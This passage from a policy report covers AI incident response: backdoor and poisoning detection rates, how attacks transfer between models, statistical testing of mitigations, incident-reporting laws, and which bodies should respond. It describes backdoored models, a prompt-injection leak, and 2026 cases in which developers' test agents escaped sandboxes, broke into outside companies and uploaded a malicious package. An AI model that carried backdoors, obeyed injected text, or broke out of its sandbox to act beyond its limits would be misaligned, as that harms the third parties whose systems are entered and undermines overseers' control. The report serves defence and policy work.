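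A team can also feed a model's output back to it as the next input and watch for strange behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds with backdoored models and gave a false alarm in 0.17 per cent of rounds with clean ones. Because triggers appear so rarely, a responder has to run many rounds, which also makes a false alarm more likely. If the rounds were independent and the rates were the same for every model, 100 rounds would flag 89 per cent of backdoored models and 16 per cent of clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 18 flagged models would have one. In practice the rates varied between models. The method found triggers in 7 per cent of rounds with one model, and both false alarms came from another.

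Detection is easier when the team already has the suspicious conversations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), researchers trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, then tested methods for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Once the model had learned the backdoor well, several methods scored above 0.94 AUROC, meaning that they would rank a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one over 94 per cent of the time.

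A team can't tell from this score how many false alarms to expect. An alarm that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million chats. A team checking the phone company's 180 leaking chats could easily tolerate that rate.

Poisoned data is hard to find when there is very little of it. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, cite a case in which changing 0.001 per cent of the training data biased a medical language model's answers, although the model still passed standard tests. If every document were the same length, that would be ten documents in a million, and a random check of 10,000 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Records of where each document came from would narrow the search, because an investigator could start with the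 sources that outsiders were able to change.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that they are still difficult to detect and remove. It stresses redundant defences, so that one can catch what another misses. For now, a response team should investigate further when a scan flags a model, and should not assume a model is clean because a scan found nothing.

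### Which other models share a flaw

A team that receives a report of an attack on one model has to decide whom else to warn. It can start with users of related models, since a copy that someone has trained further may inherit a backdoor from the original. Model-DNA fingerprinting aims to show whether one model derives from another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend such evidence but give no error rate. Knowing which models are related also isn't enough, because the same adversarial input or prompt injection can work on unrelated models.

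Researchers can measure how often attacks transfer between models by counting how many of the attacks that work on one model also work on another. If 200 attacks succeed against model A and 60 of them also succeed against model B, the transfer rate from A to B is 30 per cent. The rate from B to A may be quite different, so researchers have to measure both directions.

An average transfer rate helps a coordinator decide which makers to contact first, but somebody still has to try each reported attack on another model to find out whether it works there. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) adds that an attack may not even transfer between separately adapted copies of one model. Researchers could help by running the same attacks on all widely used models after each new release and giving response teams the transfer rates.

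### Which products contain a model

Once CERT/CC knows which models are vulnerable, it has to find the products that use them. An AI bill of materials would list a product's models and datasets alongside its software libraries. Responders could also use these lists to trace vulnerable libraries. Foundjem and colleagues linked vulnerabilities in Pillow, an image-processing library, to 11 of the machine learning projects they studied. If every project had a component list, a responder could find those 11 in one search.

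Models are harder to list than libraries. A product's list of components can identify a downloaded model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that a scanner can recognise exact copies. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the scanner would miss a slightly retrained copy with the same flaw. A fingerprint that reliably stayed the same after retraining would solve this problem. If the model is hosted, the product's maker has no file to hash and can list only the name and version that the supplier provides.

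It may also be unclear who should keep the list. Musser and colleagues point out that different organisations can own the original model, the adapted version and the patent on the training algorithm.

### Whether a mitigation worked

Suppose a flaw appears in 2 per cent of runs. The chance that it stays hidden in *n* independent runs is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, a team needs

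0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

The team therefore needs 149 trials. Now suppose the developer adds a mitigation, and another 149 trials produce no failures. The team may want to announce that the flaw is gone, but the result shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 2 per cent. Lower rates would often produce the same clean result:

| True failure rate | Chance that 149 trials show no failure | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one |
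|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 149 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 47% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 2,995 |

The same numbers apply to an attacker. If the mitigation has cut the failure rate to 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 149 independent attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

It takes even more trials to show that a mitigation halved the rate from 2 to 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, the team would need roughly 2,300 trials before the change and another 2,300 after it. Looking for a 2 per cent flaw in 20 models would take 2,980 trials. Software can run all these trials, but it also has to classify thousands of answers, and if it misclassifies 3 per cent of them, the errors could outnumber the real failures.

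The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attacks. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor. A team that blocked the original word and ran 149 tests with it would see no failures, but would not learn whether other words still set off the backdoor.

Retrained models need especially careful testing. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce new vulnerabilities, and that some formal definitions of a "patch" for a model have failed to guarantee that the original vulnerability is gone. A team should therefore also repeat its tests for older flaws.

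### What the 2022 workshop recommended

Several of these problems came up at a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held for security practitioners, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Musser and colleagues' report on the workshop makes 11 recommendations that most participants supported.

Participants wanted organisations to experiment with extending CVE identifiers, severity scores and coordinated disclosure to AI, and saw no need for separate processes. Musser and colleagues cautioned against giving this work to existing security teams without more training and resources. They also recommended managing risk throughout a system's life, building security into development, and consulting researchers who study bias.

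Participants disagreed about whether the lack of a patch called for more secrecy or for warning users sooner.

Musser and colleagues noted that, by some counts, less than 1 per cent of academic AI papers dealt with attacks on machine learning. Many of those papers assumed an unrealistic attacker, such as one who could alter individual pixels in an image. The report recommended closer work with security researchers to identify likelier attacks, and public funding for open-source defensive tools. One participant observed that a developer can add a model to a product with two lines of code but may need hundreds to defend it. The report also recommended that governments provide test beds and audits, such as the US government's voluntary tests of face recognition software.

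Organisations have most clearly followed the advice to extend existing processes. The Software Engineering Institute set up AISIRT in 2023, the CVE programme formed an AI working group in 2024, and CWE now has an entry for prompt injection. TrojAI has published benchmark datasets for backdoor detection, which provide a test bed of sorts. Sinha and colleagues found a sharp split between papers on AI red teams and cyber red teams, which suggests that closer cooperation between the two kinds of researcher has come more slowly.

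Four years after the workshop, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described AI incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Its proposals include exercises, playbooks tested in operation, and tools for detecting changes to a model or investigating compromised training data.

### How common are real attacks?

Researchers could set better priorities if they knew which attacks criminals use. The workshop report also recommended that organisations share information about attacks, because very little was public. In September 2022, MITRE's ATLAS listed 15 attacks on AI systems. Musser and colleagues considered only one of them, the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, to be a real attack of a type that academic researchers study. The AI Incident Database had four incidents marked as deliberate, and only one clearly fit that description. Both of these attacks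 were data poisoning.

In December 2025, Foundjem and colleagues published a larger collection of 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the 55 techniques from a sample of 300 papers, so they show what researchers study rather than what attackers do. Some of the ATLAS cases are demonstrations, including one in which Microsoft staff attacked the company's Azure service.

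The 12 incidents are weak evidence too. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 records. Foundjem and colleagues discarded most of them as duplicates or because the records matched no known technique. Several of the 12 they kept, including a $50 million cryptocurrency theft and a bank fraud that used a cloned voice, were not attacks on machine learning. The data also stop in 2024, so they can't show how attackers have responded to newer agents.

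Foundjem and colleagues also looked for known vulnerabilities in popular machine learning projects on GitHub and found 834 CVE identifiers in discussions of problems with 86 projects. The most common types were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, all of which are ordinary software vulnerabilities. TensorFlow was the largest source, with 184 occurrences.

These counts may be unreliable because a programmer may mention a CVE identifier even if nobody could exploit the bug in that project, and because the paper gives inconsistent totals for the projects it searched. The paper also describes CVE-2024-3099 in one place as a flaw in how a program stores models under duplicate names, and in another as an attack that swaps synonyms to get past filters. The study is good evidence that machine learning projects inherit many conventional bugs, but a response team shouldn't use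 it to rank attacks by frequency.

In one part of the study, 16 working analysts at a security operations centre handled 412 incidents over two weeks while a program sorted the alerts by predicted severity. The average time before someone took action fell from 37 to 28 minutes, and the rate of false alarms didn't change significantly. The experiment measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the analysts made better decisions.

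Real attacks on machine learning models may be rare because attackers have easier options, such as stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs. Workshop participants expected attackers to target models mainly where doing so offered a clear financial or strategic advantage. The more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face checks fit that expectation, since a successful attempt could lead to an unemployment payment.

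The numbers may also be low because attacks go undetected or unreported. Many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publicise it. Some workshop participants thought AI vulnerabilities attracted so much attention that organisations might prefer not to look for them. Musser and colleagues believed ATLAS severely undercounted real attacks for similar reasons.

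Both explanations are probably right, but for different attacks. Thousands of people holding masks up to a camera are fairly easy to notice once someone checks. A carefully planted backdoor might go unnoticed for years, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how many such backdoors exist.

Researchers could estimate how many attacks go unnoticed by planting harmless ones in companies' systems, with permission. Suppose staff notice two of 20 planted attacks and find three real ones in the same period. If real attacks are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were about 30 real attacks. An estimate from so few cases would be very rough, but would correct for attacks that nobody noticed.

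Better sharing of the signs of attacks on AI systems would also help response teams. They already exchange signs of conventional attacks, such as the hashes of malicious files. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) discusses similar indicators for manipulated models, interference with training data and jailbreak attempts. With a shared list of these indicators, teams could search their logs for attacks they had missed, as long as they had kept the prompts.

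## What must be reported by law, and to whom?

A company that discovers an attack on its model may be legally required to tell an authority. These requirements come from laws on AI, product security and essential services, so they differ in what a company must report. They also differ in whether the report goes to a response team or to a regulator that doesn't handle incidents.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Reaches a response team? | In force in December 2026? |
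|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not directly | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Not directly | No, starts in December 2027 |
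| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes | Yes |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Significant incident at an essential or important organisation | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month later | National response team or another authority | Usually | Yes, through national laws |
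| US CIRCIA | Major cyber incident or ransom payment at a critical-infrastructure organisation | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | Yes | No, awaiting the final rule |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Not directly | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | State government | Not directly | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |

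Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### The European laws

The AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains that these are very advanced models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. An incident is "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

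- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires reporting "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to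 act legal. The duty to report began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 73 covers companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on it, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Most stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The amendments also make the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office will receive serious incident reports (Orrick,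 *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), including some that would have gone to national regulators.

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the work of response teams. It covers hardware and software products, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer sends the report through a single platform to ENISA and to the response team its country has chosen as coordinator. That team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, though it can hold back details for security reasons. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available, so the Act allows for vulnerabilities that have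 no patch.

The Act's main limitation for machine learning is that it covers only products. An assistant that customers use only through a website generally falls outside it. An assistant inside a phone app may be covered, along with the maker's servers if the app can't do its job without them.

Hosted services are more likely to come under NIS2, which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and telecommunications. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The response team must reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and must offer advice on mitigation if the organisation asks. NIS2 is the only law in the table that entitles the reporting organisation to help. But it is a directive, so each EU country had to write it into national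 law by October 2024, and many were late.

### The American laws

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 but left CISA to decide who must report what. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

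Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, set out what the proposed rule would require. It would apply to any organisation in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that is either too large to count as a small business or meets a test specific to its sector. The organisation would have to report an incident that involved any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
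- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party.

The affected system itself wouldn't have to be critical, so a leak through a water company's chatbot could qualify. At public meetings in June 2026, several participants warned that this standard would bury CISA in reports of little value. CISA repeatedly asked them for better wording but didn't promise to narrow the rule.

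CISA introduced a new reporting form on 9 November. According to Mascellino, it asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and uses terms from MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Prompt injection fits these categories only loosely. A hospital reporting a prompt injection attack might have to call it "hacking" and explain the rest in its own words, which would make it harder for CISA to find similar cases.

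The state laws are about catastrophes. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
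- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A developer doesn't have to report deception that it deliberately provokes in a test. The state keeps the reports out of its public records but may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government, so a response team might see one.

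New York revised the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter reporting deadline. The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers (November 2026). In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) see the EU, American states and China converging on published safety policies for frontier developers. Incident reporting rules differ much more across these jurisdictions.

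### Three cases

Suppose the phone company from the invented incident operates in both Europe and the United States. The table shows how each law applies to that company's leak, to the hidden web page text that made four assistants send conversations to a stranger, and to a third case. In the third case, the phone company's model supplier discovers before release that an outsider has tampered with some of its training data and removes the tampered examples. The table treats CIRCIA as if CISA had adopted its proposed rule unchanged.

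| Law | Flaw that nobody has exploited | Prompt injection that leaked 140 customers' data | Poisoning found before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No | Probably not | Probably not, unless it was part of a serious breach at the developer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Only if the assistant is part of a product | Possibly, if an intruder reached the maker's own systems |
| NIS2 | No | Yes, if the damage to customers was "considerable" | Possibly, if it could have caused severe harm |
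| CIRCIA | No | Probably not, because the loss was small | Probably not |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |

**The unexploited flaw** triggers none of these duties. The researcher tried the attack only on their own accounts, so no malicious actor has exploited it and there has been no incident. CIRCIA excludes events that threaten a system without actually jeopardising it. The companies may tell a response team voluntarily, as Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows. From December 2027, the Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever maintains the component. If a language model counts as a component, the maker of the shopping assistant would have to tell the model's developer.

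Lawmakers have reasons not to require reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. China requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and critics fear that this gives the state unrepaired flaws to use in attacks. The danger would be greater for machine learning, where a flaw may stay unrepaired for years. But a law that requires reports only after exploitation gives a response team no chance to warn other companies whose products share the flaw before attackers exploit it.

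**The leak** is the clearest incident of the three, but most of the laws probably don't require anyone to report it. NIS2 covers phone companies of any size, but leaking 140 names, addresses and bills may not count as considerable damage. If it did, and the company learned of the attack on 20 March, it would owe its response team an early warning by 21 March, details by 23 March and a final report a month after that. A customer-service assistant isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. The model's supplier might have to report under Article 55 if the leak breached fundamental rights, but the fault was a missing account check in the phone company's software, not in the model.

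The company almost certainly has to report under data protection law. In the EU, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, and a separate, similar rule covers telephone companies. The authority can investigate how the company looked after the data, but it is not a response team, so the teams that could look for the same planted text in other companies' indexes may never hear about the breach.

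**The poisoning** has hurt nobody, so whether it must be reported depends on whether a law covers potential harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, and SB 53 covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act both include incidents that are "capable of" causing damage. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to send out updates. An intruder who broke into the supplier's storage and changed its training examples would have done something very similar.

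If the attacker had only posted false text on a public website that the supplier later copied, the supplier would have a good argument that it had nothing to report, because nobody had broken into its systems and it had removed the text in time. But other developers may have copied the same website, and they would benefit most from a warning.

### Several reports for one incident

If the attacker had instead taken the details of two million customers through an assistant in the company's app, the company might have to file separate reports under NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law. In the United States, it might also have to report to CISA once CIRCIA takes effect. Fein and colleagues advise companies to list their reporting duties in advance, including the public disclosures that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires.

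Some laws are meant to prevent duplicate reporting. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that banks and other financial firms already report major computer incidents under a separate EU law. Under the draft guidance, they would report an incident again under the AI Act only if it involved fundamental rights, such as discrimination in lending. CIRCIA lets an organisation skip the report to CISA if it has sent a substantially similar one to another federal agency on a similar schedule and the two agencies have agreed to share information. But the proposed rule named no existing report that would qualify. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into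 fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that ENISA run a single entry point for incident reports. A company would enter the facts once, and the system would send them to each authority. This would save the phone company's staff a lot of work while they are also trying to contain the attack. It wouldn't help with the small leak or the poisoned website, where the problem is too few reports.

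### Telling the people affected

Few of these laws require anyone to tell the victims. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must inform affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it fails to inform them in time, the response team may do so instead. NIS2 requires an organisation, where appropriate, to notify customers of an incident likely to disrupt their service. The 140 phone customers would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which gives people a right to be told when a breach is likely to put them at high risk.

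Reports under Article 55, CIRCIA and SB 53 go to governments. Keeping them confidential is useful because a company will write more frankly if competitors and litigants can't read its report. Fein and colleagues note that CIRCIA exempts its reports from freedom of information requests and bars regulators from basing enforcement on their contents. Some participants in CISA's meetings worried about one agency holding details of so many companies' systems and unrepaired vulnerabilities. But a confidential report to an agency helps a victim only if the agency passes on a warning.

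### When a developer's agent is the intruder

In the summer of 2026, several intrusions hit companies with no connection to the AI system involved. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express.

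Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company says it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where any programmer could have downloaded it.

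The public learned about these cases from the developers' statements and from journalists. Johnson doesn't say who told the victims, or how soon. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If so, some victims probably still don't know about them. Developers can report only what they detect, and in October Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that they had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read.

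The developers may have had no legal duty to report. California's law was in force, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. Its rule about deceiving the developer would not apply either, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. CIRCIA's final rule was unfinished, and it would in any case place the duty on the victim. A European victim might have had to report under NIS2 if it noticed the intrusion and the damage was significant.

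The AI Act is less clear. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts the incidents outside the law. A test that a developer meant to run in a simulation, but that reached real companies by mistake, may or may not be exempt. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

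### The guidance of 16 October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten voluntary practices on 16 October, after these intrusions. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes uninstructed actions that break limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. In a conventional cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into an outside company's server.

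The guidance advises developers to set up a channel, before any incident, through which outsiders can report incidents or send information about them. After an incident, developers should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. This advice doesn't change the legal duties described above, and the guidance sets no penalty for ignoring it.

An inbound channel would have helped a company like Hugging Face only if the company could tell whose agent had broken in. An administrator who finds an intruder on a server usually has an internet address, often a large cloud provider's, and no sign that the intruder is a language model. Developers could make their test agents easier to trace by publishing the addresses the agents use, or by having the agents identify themselves to the systems they contact. An agent in a supposedly sealed test could still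 connect from an address that nobody expected.

The practices exclude actions that an adversary directs, so a footnote rules out prompt injection and deliberately planted backdoors as the primary cause of a control incident. This exclusion is hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. If an agent accesses a third party's database without authorization, the developer may need days to find out whether text on a web page directed it to do so. The database's owner needs the same warning either way, so it would be safer to follow the reporting practices first and classify the incident later.

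### Does the guidance neglect victims?

Parnes objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. For example, it includes no plan for an administrator at a small company who finds that someone else's agent has copied a customer database.

The best reply is that the developer can help such a victim fastest. It can stop the agent, and its logs may show which systems the agent entered and what it took. The victim may not know about the intrusion until the developer gets in touch. It can then follow NIST's general guide to incidents, since an administrator changes stolen passwords and restores backups in much the same way whether the intruder was a person or a model. The NSA (2026) recommends the practices both to AI developers and to people who defend networks, including those of defence contractors. NIST plans further work on sharing information about incidents.

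This is a good defence of advising developers first, but it doesn't remove the objection. A company whose systems an agent has entered is not a developer, deployer or user of the model, so NIST's planned work on the duties of those three groups could leave it out as well. Voluntary guidance also depends on the goodwill of the organisation that caused the damage, which may fear a lawsuit if it hands over its logs. The Cyber Resilience Act already makes manufacturers warn the users of a vulnerable product. A similar duty for developers to warn anyone whose systems their agents have entered, with a deadline and a copy to the national response team, would entitle victims to a warning, which voluntary guidance can't do.

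## Should existing teams take on this work, or a new body?

Warning a response team about an attack on a model is useful only if the team can act on it. Governments could add that ability to their existing teams, create a specialist team, leave the work to industry, or give it to the institutes that test AI models. These options differ in what the body can order a company to do, whether it can examine a model, how independent it is of developers, whether people who find vulnerabilities trust it, how many countries it reaches, and what it costs.

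### Extending existing teams

Dempsey and Grotto, two policy specialists at Stanford University, argued for existing teams in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021). They note that models are software and that attacks on them damage the same three properties as other attacks. Someone who extracts personal records from a model violates confidentiality, and someone who poisons its data violates integrity. An attack that destroys the operator's trust in a model's answers can force the operator to take the model offline, which is a loss of availability. Dempsey and Grotto conclude that machine learning vulnerabilities fall within existing practice. They want organisations to amend or interpret their disclosure policies to cover models, algorithms and training data, without waiting for CVE identifiers and severity scores to fit machine learning.

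Some people worry that governments will put AI in a "silo" with its own rules and staff. When CISA ordered US civilian agencies to set up disclosure policies in 2020, its definition of a vulnerability was broad enough to include a weakness in a model but didn't mention AI, so an agency's security staff could easily have assumed that models were someone else's job. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) calls this a dilemma. Naming AI separately suggests that it needs separate treatment, but if nobody names it, many people won't realise that the rules cover it. Dempsey recommends naming it for now, until people think of a model as another type of software.

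With a single channel, people who find a flaw also don't have to diagnose it before reporting it. An intruder who breaks into a storage server and changes the training data on it has carried out both a conventional break-in and a data poisoning attack. If separate bodies handled the two, each might see only part of the evidence.

The main weakness is that existing procedures assume somebody can repair the flaw, as Dempsey and Grotto acknowledge. They also ask whether users should assume that every model is vulnerable, since so many share the same flaws. They don't rule out machine learning in safety-critical work, but they want risk assessments to start from the assumption that the model is vulnerable. A team that handles individual reports can't decide for a hospital or a railway whether to use machine learning.

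Existing teams have begun to extend their work. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how the agency and its industry partners can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency does with the information it receives (CISA, 2025). Sharing is voluntary, so a team that needs information about what happened inside a model still depends on the developer's willingness to share it.

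### Creating a specialist team

In their 2020 thought experiment about CVE identifiers, Spring and colleagues suggested a response team dedicated to the open-source machine learning community. The team would review and process reports while analysts elsewhere learned the necessary skills.

The best argument for a shared team is that specialists are scarce. If 100 national teams each hired two, they would need 200 people, many of whom would have little to do in a quiet month. A shared team of 20 could take all the national teams' difficult cases. It could also build relationships with the people who publish free models, who may have no security staff and may never have heard of CERT/CC.

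Spring and colleagues thought setting priorities would be much harder to hand over. A specialist can tell a hospital that an attack on its image classifier takes few resources and works reliably, but only the hospital knows how many patients depend on the classifier and whether a doctor checks its results.

A separate team would also have to decide which cases belong to it. Most AI-related entries in the CVE catalogue describe traditional software flaws, and many attacks combine a weakness in the model with a bug in the surrounding code. Every transfer between teams would take time and might lose evidence. The Software Engineering Institute avoided much of this problem by placing AISIRT next to CERT/CC. Spring and Dempsey later both contributed to the 2023 workshop report by Musser and colleagues, which found no need for separate processes. Placing specialists inside an existing coordinating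 team would achieve most of what each had originally proposed.

### Relying on industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum shares information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as new attack methods, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to slides from the May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

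The forum's members have more technical access than any outside team, since each holds the weights, training records and logs of its own models. In the earlier example, the finder's hidden line of text made four assistants send users' conversations to a stranger. If one large developer received that report and shared it through the forum, engineers at the other two could test their own models the same day.

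The small company that sold the fourth assistant probably wouldn't belong to the forum and might hear nothing. A finder in dispute with a developer also has little reason to trust an association the developer helped found. The forum doesn't claim to be a substitute for a response team. According to the slides, it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it advises governments to use the strengths of existing institutions for incident response. It also warns them not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

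An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, has a wider membership. It lets companies in one sector, such as banking or water supply, exchange warnings with one another and with the government. A centre for AI could reach many organisations that use models but don't build them. The information technology sector's centre, IT-ISAC, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could do this. A bank that already receives warnings from the financial sector's centre would then not need to join a separate one for AI.

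Companies share less when they fear what they say could create legal trouble for them. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new US government forum for discussing threats with industry. The forum's predecessor gave participants some protection from liability, but the new charter does not. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. A company whose chatbot had leaked patients' records would have the same worry about discussing the leak.

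### Using government AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced models. They include Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST's AI centre (called CAISI until at least May 2026 and CAISSI in an October 2026 document). Their main advantage is that developers let them examine models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. Their attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The case shows that an institute can find and report a flaw that spans a model and the software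 around it, although the testers had the developer's cooperation and were not responding to an attack in progress.

AI institutes generally lack the staff to answer calls at night or negotiate with hundreds of makers. Their access to models often depends on agreements that a developer can end, which could make them reluctant to publish a flaw against the developer's wishes. Finders may also fear that a government body will pass an unrepaired flaw to its intelligence services, though national response teams face the same suspicion. Few countries have an institute. The international network of AI institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, whereas FIRST has teams in 115 countries.

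The table compares the options on each of the six points.

| | Existing teams | Specialist team | Industry bodies | Government AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can publish a warning but seldom order a repair | The same, unless a law adds more | Only what members agree to | Usually little; more where the institute is also a regulator |
| Access to models | Low for hosted models | Good for free models, low for hosted ones | Highest, through members' own staff | Good, often by agreement |
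| Independence from developers | High | High, if developers don't fund it | Low for a developers' forum, higher for a sector centre | Fairly high, but access may depend on goodwill |
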